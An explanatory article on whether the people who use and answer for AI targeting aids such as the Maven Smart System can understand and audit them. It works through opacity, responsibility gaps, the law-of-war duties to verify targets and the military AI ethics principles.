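# Human understanding and auditability of AI in military decision-making

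## What are military decision-support systems, and why are they hard to understand?

A military decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker information, rankings or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces use such systems to search drone video for vehicles, merge reports from many sensors on one map, propose targets, and draft alternative plans, called courses of action, for a commander to choose from. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once someone has switched it on. Computers have advised officers for decades, but much of the advice now comes from artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning models that learned their behaviour from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Most of these military AI systems are still in research and development, though some are in service,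 according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of West Point cadets with the general public.

The people who use these systems, and the people who are accountable for the results, often cannot see or follow how a system reaches its output. This is called opacity. Its several causes are easier to see by following a single target through the process.

### One target nomination, step by step

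A target nomination is a formal proposal to attack a particular object or person. In a hypothetical example, a drone passes over a missile launcher under netting beside a warehouse.

The drone's video is one input among many. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its targeting platform in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. At this stage, sensors supply pictures, radar returns and intercepted signals, which does not require AI.

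AI is first used at the detection stage. Engineers train a computer-vision model on labelled images that include launchers. When part of a video frame resembles those launchers, a yellow box appears round it on the analyst's screen, and the analyst checks the label. Software screens the imagery first because there is too much for people to review. Maxar, a satellite-imaging company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. This volume also limits the analyst's check. An analyst can reject a box round a fuel truck, but if the model misses a launcher, no box appears and perhaps nobody ever looks at that frame.

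The next step is data fusion, in which software, with or without AI, matches the detection to other records, such as a radar track, an intercepted call or yesterday's satellite image, and shows the result as one object on a map. If the software wrongly links a call from the warehouse to the launcher, the map still shows one symbol, so an officer looking at the screen has little chance of spotting the mistake.

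Software may then rank weapons against a target, or it may rank targets. CSIS describes Maven's recommendation algorithm as ranking the aircraft and other assets that could carry out a strike, which the user compares by time to strike, distance and fuel. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes systems that score individuals by how likely they are inferred to be a threat and flag the highest scores for possible lethal action. The paper argues that humans keep the gravest judgements when software processes intelligence, but can offload the question of who might live or die when software nominates targets. The boundary is less firm in practice, because an analyst who looks only at the objects software has boxed is already working from a selection. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used a language model through Maven to generate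 and prioritise targets in the 2026 Iran campaign.

The officer sees all this on a display, as a map, an ordered list and perhaps a score. *Stop Saying "AI"* also points out that the order and wording of a recommendation can predispose people to accept it, even when the decision is entirely theirs.

A judge advocate, a military lawyer attached to the command, then advises on whether the launcher is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians in the warehouse would be excessive. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law holds the commander responsible but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the process. In its description of the public Maven demonstrations, CSIS goes straight from the choice of a weapon to the order to strike, without explaining what the lawyer sees or when.

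Finally, the commander approves or refuses. By then, AI may have shaped the commander's written briefings as well as the on-screen display. Officials frequently used Maven's AI to compile one-page briefs for their superiors, according to a source in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report. Rozouvan (2026) writes in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that Palantir, the company behind Maven, can automate parts of its platform until a person's only role is to approve the target, while the system connects sensor to weapon. That person is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking or to miss what the machine did not flag.

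### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, at first to label drone imagery. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took its place. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, which includes separate models for recognising targets. Users see those models' detections alongside other information on a platform called the Maven Smart System. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed list the system's baseline functions as battlespace management, target management, AI-enabled planning and execution, computer-vision detections, help with disclosing intelligence to allies, and generative AI. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*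 (2026) adds logistics, force readiness and budgeting to its uses.

Several organisations share responsibility for Maven. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, produced the computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. In a March 2026 memo, the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered oversight of the platform moved to the Chief Digital and AI Office, gave future contracting to the Army and made Maven a programme of record, which secures it stable long-term funding. Reuters saw the memo, and Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) relays its report. A Marine Corps message of October 2026 describes the platform as government-owned and contractor-operated, according to a second-hand account, The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps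 expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. A commander who wants to know why the model drew a box around the launcher may therefore need answers from the agency that trained the model, the office that oversees the platform and the company that operates it.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 in 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*), and Poland has since signed a contract for the software (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

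One exercise series shows the appeal of these systems. In 2023–2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff behind it. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The exercises support the claim about speed and staffing, but CSIS gives no error rate to support the claim about quality. It notes only that the interface lets humans validate labels.

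Large language models, which have learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, go beyond detection by letting users ask questions in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Palantir's tools include one for working with documents that users upload, one that provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and one for building and releasing new functions without writing code. One anonymous NGA official estimated that computer vision had increased targeting speed tenfold and language models a further fivefold. A paragraph about an enemy's intent is harder to check than a label such as "launcher", which an analyst can compare with a single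 image.

Anthropic's Claude first filled this role. After a dispute over the terms of use, the Pentagon said in October 2026 that it had stopped using the company's products. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as saying, "It's already been replaced." According to his remarks in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, the department now relies on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

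### Rules, classifiers and language models

How thoroughly anyone can inspect the launcher nomination depends on which component produced each part. An auditor with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access can also see its weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal computations.

Some components are hand-written rules, such as "do not propose an aircraft that lacks the fuel to return". An engineer with white-box access can read the rule, work out its result for any input and identify the line that produced it. Thousands of interacting rules are hard to survey, but a patient person can still retrace how they produced any result.

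The launcher detector is a trained classifier, and no line of its code describes a launcher. Training adjusted a very large number of weights until the outputs matched the labels on the training images. The detector turns the pixels of a frame into a score, and the box appears if the score passes a threshold. A reviewer can learn little from reading the weights, so testing is the main method of inspection. The same frame, weights and settings normally produce the same score, and testers can run labelled images through the detector and count misses and false alarms. Their results hold for the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which testers have shown the system to perform acceptably.

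Even a sound test figure is easy to misread. Suppose the detector finds 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles. Among 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, it will draw boxes around 95 launchers and 495 other vehicles, so only about one box in six holds a launcher. In a depot where half the vehicles are launchers, 95 in 100 of the same detector's boxes would be right. An analyst who knows only the "95 per cent" therefore cannot tell how far to trust a box.

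Language models are even harder to predict. They produce text one small piece at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. One different draw early in an answer changes what follows, so an officer who asks twice whether the vehicle by the warehouse is a launcher may read "probably" the first time and "the evidence is insufficient" the second. Engineers can make the software always take the most probable piece, which removes most of this variation, but a small change in the question or the documents supplied with it can still alter the answer. Testers therefore have to run each question many times, phrase it many ways, and have someone judge the free-text answers. Kane and Chaudhry add that generative models do many tasks and change constantly, unlike the fixed, single-task systems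 the Pentagon has fielded for years, so a test before deployment soon goes out of date.

### Where the opacity comes from

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by users' lack of technical training, and by the scale and complexity of machine-learning models. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) applies her scheme to the military and stresses that opacity depends on the user as well as the machine. Software that is understandable in principle can still be opaque to the officer using it.

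Of the reasons these systems are hard to understand, complexity is the one that a better algorithm could reduce. Engineers can sometimes use a simpler model, or add a tool that gives reasons for an output (known as explainable AI). *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that people have little reason to trust a system if they don't understand how it works, because it will always be partly unpredictable to them. That goes too far for a detector with a long test record, because its users may know quite well how often it fails, and in what weather, without knowing why.

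Secrecy makes military decision-support systems hard to understand, and no algorithm removes it. Companies protect their code and weights, and armed forces classify what a system does and how well it does it. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) write that security restrictions and limited disclosure make it difficult to assess the maturity of existing software for planning courses of action. They therefore propose their own architecture, based on publicly available doctrine. Open-weight models partly reduce commercial secrecy, since a defence ministry can host and examine them itself. However, publishing the weights does not disclose the training data, and the military set-up around the model stays classified.

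Users who lack technical training mainly need teaching and practice. A clearer display reduces the skill they need, but they still have to learn what a score means and when to doubt it.

Maven is also hard to understand because it is assembled from many suppliers' parts, a cause that Burrell's list leaves out. Palantir integrates the platform, NGA has trained vision models, and the contractor Everforth ECS offers computer vision, a toolbox for running models and a data centre, according to its brochure, *Maven Overview* (2026). Other companies supply the language models. Suppose the detector gives the launcher a middling score, the fusion software passes it on as a plain "detection", and the language model writes that a launcher is present. Every part has worked as its maker intended, but the final text omits the detector's uncertainty. When a part is replaced, the system's behaviour has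 to be checked again. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, told the BBC that the slow removal of Claude showed that such models are not "plug and play", while Sankar, whose company sells the platform, maintains that the change had no operational impact. An analyst cannot tell from either remark whether the new model goes wrong in the same places as the old one. Testing the whole assembled system and recording what passes from one part to the next would help with these problems in a way that a better model would not.

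### Six terms that people confuse

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, notes that researchers often use explainability, interpretability, understandability and transparency interchangeably. The differences matter for military purposes because a force can buy or order one of these properties and still lack the others.

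| Term | Meaning | In the launcher nomination |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A given person has access to the relevant facts about a system: its data, design, tests and limits | The commander's staff can read the detector's test report |
| Explainability | The system, or a tool applied to it, can give reasons for an output that a person can follow | The screen highlights the part of the image that raised the score |
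| Understanding | A person can predict when the system will be right or wrong, and act on that | The analyst knows that netting over a fuel truck often triggers a false box, and looks again |
| Traceability | Someone can link an output to the data, model version, settings and human actions that produced it | A log holds the frame, the version, the threshold and the name of whoever validated the label |
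| Auditability | Someone other than the developer or user can check, from records and tests, whether the system and its users met stated requirements | An inspector can open the log, rerun the frame and compare the result with the required error rate |
| Accountability | An identified person or body must answer for a decision and can face consequences | The commander answers for the strike |

Understanding in this sense does not require knowing the model's inner workings. An analyst who has checked thousands of boxes may have learned where the detector fails, even though it gives no reasons. She can then practise calibrated reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Conversely, an explanation can persuade a reader without making her better at spotting the next error. A language model can produce a fluent paragraph on why the vehicle is a launcher,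 but that paragraph is itself an output of the model and may not describe the computation behind the first answer. Transparency alone does not produce understanding either if an officer has four minutes to read a 300-page test report.

A perfect log makes a system's decisions traceable without making them explainable. For example, it can show that version 12 of a detector scored a frame above the threshold at 04:10 and that a named sergeant accepted the label, but not why the detector gave the frame that score. Even with this log, the system can't be audited if outside inspectors aren't allowed to access the network where the log is stored, or if nobody wrote down what error rate the detector had to meet.

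Accountability can exist without any of the rest. In Lyngaas's report for CNN, a Pentagon official said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". By that standard, they must answer for the attack on the launcher even if the commander had no idea how the box came to be on the screen and the log had been lost.

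## Why should anyone have to understand the system?

An armed force can hold a commander answerable for a strike no matter how little he knew about the software behind it. Many philosophers think this is not enough, because a person who could not have known what he was doing is not fully to blame for it. The law also gives commanders duties to carry out before an attack, and it is hard to see how they can do so with advice they cannot evaluate.

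### The responsibility gap

The moral argument starts from the familiar idea that people are responsible for an act only if they knew, or should have known, the relevant facts and were free to act otherwise. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled vial has caused the patient's death, but if she had no reason to doubt the label, most people would blame whoever mislabelled the vial.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applied this idea to machines that learn. With an ordinary machine, he argues, the maker hands control to the operator through the operating manual. The manual lists what the machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for those results. If the machine does something else, the maker is at fault. Nobody can write such a list for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines an office lift that keeps adjusting to the traffic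 and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no operator did anything wrong. His "responsibility gap" is the growing class of cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

A launcher detector differs from the lift if engineers freeze its weights and test it before release, because they then have some chance of knowing what it will do. Another of Matthias's examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in places with no senior pathologist, is closer to military advice. He considers having an expert confirm every diagnosis but rejects the idea, because with an expert on hand nobody would need the program. Military decision-support systems are supposed to have such an expert, the analyst or the commander. But the volume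 of imagery that makes the software useful also leaves this expert little time to check the software's output. Matthias adds that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do. A commander looking at one symbol that software has assembled from many sensors is in roughly that position.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) argues that understanding a system matters more in war than in an office because someone must be able to answer for every death, above all the deaths of civilians. Sparrow says that killing people without this accountability treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. The rules of war also need identifiable people to apply to. Sparrow then imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and asks who is to blame. The programmers had warned buyers that it might attack the wrong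 targets, and they could not control what it learned later. The commander did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it in a sense that a grieving family would recognise. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

When a system only advises, a person still makes the choice, and Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids the problem for now. But he also describes a case where the problem returns. A fighter pilot's display uses AI to turn radar data into moving icons that show whether each aircraft is a friend or an enemy, how dangerous it is and where it is heading. The pilot has seconds to act and no other way to get this information. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon is wrong.

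The same thing could happen with the launcher beside the warehouse. Suppose it was actually a fuel truck, and the strike killed its driver. The analyst had accepted a box that looked right, the fusion software had matched it to an intercepted call, and the commander had relied on both. The engineers had published an accurate error rate. Everyone acted sensibly, but nobody had enough information to prevent the death.

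This doesn't prove that opaque advice is always wrong. Matthias gives the example of a Mars vehicle lost in a sandstorm, for which nobody is to blame, and Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war. Sparrow objects to ways of fighting that typically leave nobody responsible. One wrong box would not fit that description, but a force comes much closer if it fields a detector that often makes errors and never tells the analysts when to expect them. Even then, the responsibility gap may be smaller than it looks, because some official decided to field the detector on those terms.

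### Tracking and tracing

People who want to close the gap usually ask for meaningful human control, the standard that humans must have real influence over a system's effects and real responsibility for them. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) says that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that it has no agreed definition and is not part of the law of war.

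In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define such control precisely. As Liu and Xu explain, they built on a theory of everyday responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an act if it came from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. They were thinking of autonomous weapons, but meant the conditions to apply to automated decision-making more widely.

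Tracking means that the people, software and displays together respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The test for this is adapted from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. For example, they must report children at the target if there are any, and report none if there are none. They must do so across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that have not yet occurred, and the plan of attack must change accordingly.

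A system can pass its tests and still fail this condition. One image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies did very well, but researchers found that it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. In the same way, a detector trained mostly on images of launchers parked beside large sheds might be responding partly to the sheds.

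Tracing concerns people. Among all those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, at least one must meet two requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The same person understands that others may rightly blame them for those effects.

The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver who hits someone is in no state to control the car, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive.

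The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose the engineers know that netting over a fuel truck often makes the detector produce a false box, but they assume the commander will deal with it. The commander knows he will answer for the strike, but thinks the detector hardly ever fails. The organisation as a whole has the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, but no single person has both, so the condition fails. Telling the commander about the netting would help, but adding another signature to the form would not. Designers also have a duty to build systems so that users can find out beforehand whether they can rely on them.

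Tracing doesn't require everyone to understand the system, or anyone to follow the computation through the weights, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can meet its requirements at present. They cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous drone. It includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the chance of switching it off in time, the enemy's ability to tamper with its software and the training of its operators. A commander who receives only advice from a system doesn't need to consider whether it can be switched off in time, but most of the list still applies.

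The phrase "in a position to understand" weakens the condition, because a colonel who has a test report but hasn't read it is arguably in that position. Meeting both conditions also doesn't make an attack right, since a commander who knowingly uses a system for an unlawful attack has full control of the system and full responsibility for the attack.

### What the law requires before an attack

Under the law of war, the need to understand a system comes from rules about particular attacks, although no rule says that a commander must understand software. Most of the rules about attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 countries have joined.

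| Duty | Article | In the launcher nomination | Countries outside the Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | 57(2)(a)(i) | Check by other means that the boxed object is a launcher | Bound by custom |
| Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or minimise harm to civilians | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Use a smaller bomb, or wait until the warehouse is empty | Bound by custom |
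| Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | 57(2)(a)(iii) | Weigh the workers' lives against the loss of the launcher to the enemy | Bound by custom |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive | 57(2)(b) | Stop when a later image shows a fuel truck | Bound by custom |
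| Determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | 36 | Examine the targeting software before units receive it | Disputed |

Customary law is general practice that states accept as binding, and it applies whether or not they have joined a treaty. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Customary law still requires both to take feasible precautions and refrain from disproportionate attacks. Lawyers disagree on whether it also requires a formal review of new weapons. The United States carries out such reviews under its own policy.

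"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. If a second drone could look under the netting within five minutes and the launcher shows no sign of firing, the commander should send the drone. But if the launcher is about to fire on a town, he may have to decide with the information he has.

In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, stresses that the people using a system must comply with the law, since the system cannot. They have to judge whether an attack is lawful from all the information reasonably available, including the software's output, and someone who attacks based on that output alone is only a "human rubber stamp".

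An officer needs some idea of how reliable the output is to combine it with other information. Where launchers are rare, an officer who reads the detector's "95 per cent" as the chance that a box contains a launcher has made a serious mistake before verification starts. The Protocol doesn't explicitly require officers to know such things, but it is hard to carry out the duty to verify without knowing them.

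Judging proportionality is harder, because no formula says how many civilian deaths are excessive. Armed forces already use AI in weighing expected harm to civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The ICRC notes that in some countries computers estimate the likely civilian casualties, and commanders treat the figure as one source among several. Even a correct estimate leaves the moral judgement of whether destroying one launcher justifies that many deaths. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* traces the urge to quantify targeting back to the Vietnam War, and insists that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. For a commander who sees an estimate of two deaths, this would include asking what the software counted and whether that included the warehouse's night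 shift.

Courts judge such decisions by what the attacker could have known at the time. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. Lawyers often call this the reasonable commander test. It protects officers who were careful but unlucky, and it does not require them to know how an algorithm works.

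"Reasonable use" could count for or against relying on AI. An officer who has learned that netting fools the detector, and strikes a netted vehicle without checking further, is not making reasonable use of what he knows. An officer who ignores a warning about civilians from a system with an excellent record in the same conditions may be failing to do so too. The standard could also slip if every commander accepts what the software recommends, because acceptance may come to look like what a reasonable commander does.

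Weapon reviews are useful because they give specialists time to study a system months before a commander consults it for a few minutes. The ICRC holds that countries must include decision-support software in these reviews when it is part of a weapon or of the process for using one. It says reviewers should examine how users behave as well as how the software works, and repeat the review after any change to the software's function or effects. Replacing the language model in a targeting platform would therefore probably call for a new review. For other AI that informs decisions to use force or detain people, the ICRC recommends reviews at least as good practice, citing every country's duty to respect the Geneva Conventions and ensure respect for them.

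The ICRC goes further with autonomous weapons, arguing that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects with reasonable certainty and that a weapon too opaque for this is indiscriminate by nature. In August 2026 its representative again called for a ban on such "unpredictable autonomous weapons" (Al-Monitor, 2026). For systems that give advice, the ICRC recommends displays that let users see how inputs led to outputs and challenge the result, but it proposes no general ban on opaque advice. This difference makes sense as long as someone can compare the advice with other evidence. When there is no time to do so or no other source, as with Sparrow's pilot, an advisory system is about as dangerous as a weapon that selects its own targets.

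### Can a record of reliability replace an explanation?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In 2019 the bioethicist Alex John London used cases like this to argue that medicine should judge diagnostic AI by its tested accuracy and not sacrifice accuracy for explanations. Theories about why a treatment works have often been wrong, while a good trial shows whether patients recover.

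The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood makes a similar argument about war. His paper *AI, Trust, and Teaming* raises concerns about unpredictability but concludes that trust does not require transparency. He imagines an opaque system that has worked in many different tests and has always held back when the target was unclear or many civilians were near. People would reasonably call it capable and reliable, and perhaps even ethical. He also points out that soldiers trust each other without being able to see into each other's minds.

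This reply succeeds for some tasks, because users can know how often a detector fails without knowing why. Matthias is too strict in rejecting statistics as an answer. He writes that the 97 per cent of lifts that run almost perfectly are no guarantee against errors and don't settle who is responsible for one. But a statistic can justify a decision about a single case if the case resembles those that the testers measured. Gunners, for example, know that some shells land off target, and they may still fire if the expected spread is acceptable.

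Test results often don't carry over to war, because the enemy adapts. An enemy who learns what a detector looks for will hide it or build decoys. The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting starts, because each side tries to act in ways the other does not expect. Aspirin doesn't have this problem, since headaches don't adapt to it, but antibiotics do, and doctors have to keep checking that they still work against bacteria.

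A detector's good test record can become outdated when the enemy changes its methods, as an invented example shows. The detector originally drew 590 boxes among 10,000 vehicles, and 95 of the boxes held launchers. The enemy then covers its 100 launchers with a new kind of netting, and the detector finds only 60 of them. The enemy also sets out 200 plywood decoys, and the detector flags 180. With the same 495 false alarms from ordinary vehicles, the detector now draws 735 boxes, and about one in twelve holds a launcher, down from one in six. The detector has not changed, and its test report still gives the old figures.

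An analyst who knows that the detector responds to a long straight edge under netting can guess, before any statistics show it, that plywood will fool the detector. Without such knowledge, the force depends on new tests. The ICRC recommends testing against an enemy's likely deceptions, testing again when results in the field disappoint, and telling users about the limits of the tests, including whether they were run only in simulation. Getting new figures from the field requires someone to find out what was under the netting, which can take weeks in a war and sometimes never happens.

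A record of reliability also covers only what the testers measured. Wood's paper gives the example of a system that dependably finds and hits enemy vehicles but takes no account of nearby civilians. Testers could score the software's estimates of civilian casualties against later counts, but not a judgement about whether the deaths were excessive, because there are no correct answers to check it against. London's argument is therefore strongest for a narrow task with a checkable result, in conditions close to those of the tests. It gives a commander little reason to accept a recommendation to strike without knowing what the recommendation is based on.

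### Can commanders accept responsibility without understanding?

A different reply is that commanders choose to use these systems and can answer for that choice. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still to blame, even though the result is random. Sparrow makes a similar comparison with artillery. He accepts that the officer who decided to fire remains responsible, as long as autonomy only means that a weapon is somewhat unpredictable.

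Others have tried to make this a general solution. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that people could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke) argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Both papers are about autonomous weapons, but their proposals would be easier to apply to software that only advises, because a person already approves each strike.

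These proposals ensure that there is someone to punish, but not that this person deserves it. Sparrow's complaint was partly that officers might take the blame for things they could not control. Consent makes this less unfair if it is free and informed. An officer who would lose her command by refusing to use the targeting platform has not consented very freely. If nobody has told her how often the software is wrong, she doesn't know what she has agreed to answer for.

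The examples of the coin and the shell support some need for understanding. Everyone knows that a coin toss is random, and gunners have tables that show how widely their shells scatter. The drunk driver is to blame because he knew how drink affects driving. In each case, the person understood the risk when he made his choice. A commander who adopts an opaque system can also understand the risk, but only if he knows roughly how often the system fails, in what conditions, and with what results. He may not need to understand each recommendation as it arrives if he or an adviser understood the system well enough when they decided to use it.

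The legal duty to verify a target exists to protect the people near it. A commander who skips a check he had time for breaches that duty, even if he takes full responsibility.

### Users as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood proposes that people treat opaque systems much as soldiers treat combat dogs. A handler can't explain what goes on in her dog's head, but she has worked with it long enough to sense when something is wrong. She decides when to take off the muzzle and is responsible for what happens next. Wood wants users of military AI to become "handlers" in this sense. He thinks the word "user" suggests a simple tool, like a hammer, and makes people less alert to surprises.

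The proposal covers the whole life of a system:

- During training, handlers see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break the system themselves.
- In the field, they decide whether to rely on it, and must halt a strike that would put civilians at too much risk.
- Afterwards, they help the technicians to find out what went wrong, and have a say in any retraining.

Wood believes that this experience gives people sound "gut feelings" about a system, which are useful when there is no time to study an explanation. He accepts that some technical knowledge is also necessary. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but they are not always better at predicting what the animals will do.

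Wood also sets out where the comparison with dogs fails. A dog that panics makes one mistake in one place, while a fault in networked software can appear on many platforms at once. Handlers can learn to notice the fear or frenzy that makes a dog go wrong, but they would have to learn quite different warning signs for AI, which goes wrong through programming errors, poor or deliberately poisoned training data, and enemy electronic warfare. People can become too fond of machines as well. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who brought in a wrecked robot, in tears, and asked the repair shop to put "Scooby-Doo" back together.

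Software that only gives advice raises further difficulties. A dog handler sees at once whether the dog has found the explosives, but an analyst who passes on a target nomination may never hear what was there. Without that feedback, months of use could make her more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. Maven also has tens of thousands of users, who can't all help to train its models, especially the language models that commercial companies develop. Anyone who had learned from experience when Claude was likely to be wrong had to start again when the Pentagon dropped it.

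A smaller version of Wood's proposal is more practical. A few people in each headquarters could work with the developers, try to fool each new version of the system before their unit relies on it, follow up a sample of nominations to learn which were right, and have the authority to tell the commander not to use the system that day. That work would teach them when the system is likely to be wrong. The proposal is therefore an expensive way of gaining understanding, so a force cannot use it as a reason to do without that understanding.

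## What do military ethical principles require, and are they followed?

Armed forces have promised in writing that the relevant personnel will understand their AI. The Pentagon did so in 2020, followed by NATO in 2021 and the British Ministry of Defence in 2022, and more than 50 countries have since endorsed a similar text. The promises cover both weapons and software that only gives advice. They don't specify how much understanding is enough. In 2026, the United States shifted its attention to other qualities of AI.

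### Four clauses compared

The American clause, "Traceable", is one of five AI ethics principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had spent 15 months drafting them. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, the Pentagon will develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes and operational methods", including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources and design procedures and documentation".

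The name of the American "Traceable" principle is a little misleading. The principle requires that people can inspect how engineers built the system, but not that anyone log what produced each output. A project could have excellent design files and still keep no record of who accepted which output. A neighbouring principle, "Reliable", partly fills this gap by requiring well-defined uses and testing within those uses throughout a system's life.

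The British principle of "Understanding", set out in the 2022 policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires that relevant individuals appropriately understand AI systems "and their outputs", and that designers build in the means of doing so. The mention of outputs matters to analysts, who work with a system's outputs and never see its design files. The statement also accepts that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. In those cases, the ministry must be able to audit either the system or its outputs to a level that satisfies the people formally responsible for the system. This is a practical compromise, but it lets the officer who wants to use the system decide whether the audit was good enough.

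NATO's allies agreed on their principles for AI in October 2021. Under "Explainability and Traceability", AI applications are to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods, sources and procedures. NATO or its member countries are to verify and validate the applications. Despite its title, the clause doesn't require a system to give reasons for any particular output, and it doesn't specify who has to understand the system.

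The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department launched in February 2023, covers understanding and audit in separate measures. One says countries should train the people who use a system, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make sound judgements in context, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. The other says methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be transparent to a country's own relevant defence personnel, who should also be able to audit them.

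| Text | Who must understand | What must be open to audit, and to whom | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "Traceable" principle (2020) | "Relevant personnel" | Methods, data sources, design procedures and documents; no auditor named | Pentagon policy, not law |
| NATO "Explainability and Traceability" (2021) | Nobody named | Applications, through NATO or national checks | Political commitment |
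| UK "Understanding" principle (2022) and directive JSP 936 (2024) | "Relevant individuals" | The system or its outputs, to the satisfaction of those formally responsible | Compulsory for ministry staff where the directive uses "must", with room for exceptions |
| Political Declaration (2023) | People who use a system or approve its use | Methods, data sources, design procedures and documents; the country's own defence personnel | Not legally binding |

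The declaration comes closest to covering the commander in the launcher example because it mentions the people who approve a system's use, but its legal force is among the weakest. None of the four texts gives a right of inspection to a parliament, a court or the family of someone killed in a strike. NATO's clause allows someone outside the force that owns a system to check it, but it also allows each country to check its own systems. An internal check can count as an audit if the inspectors are independent of the system's builders and users, as a ministry's test office might be but the project's own engineers would not.

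### How Britain turned its principle into orders

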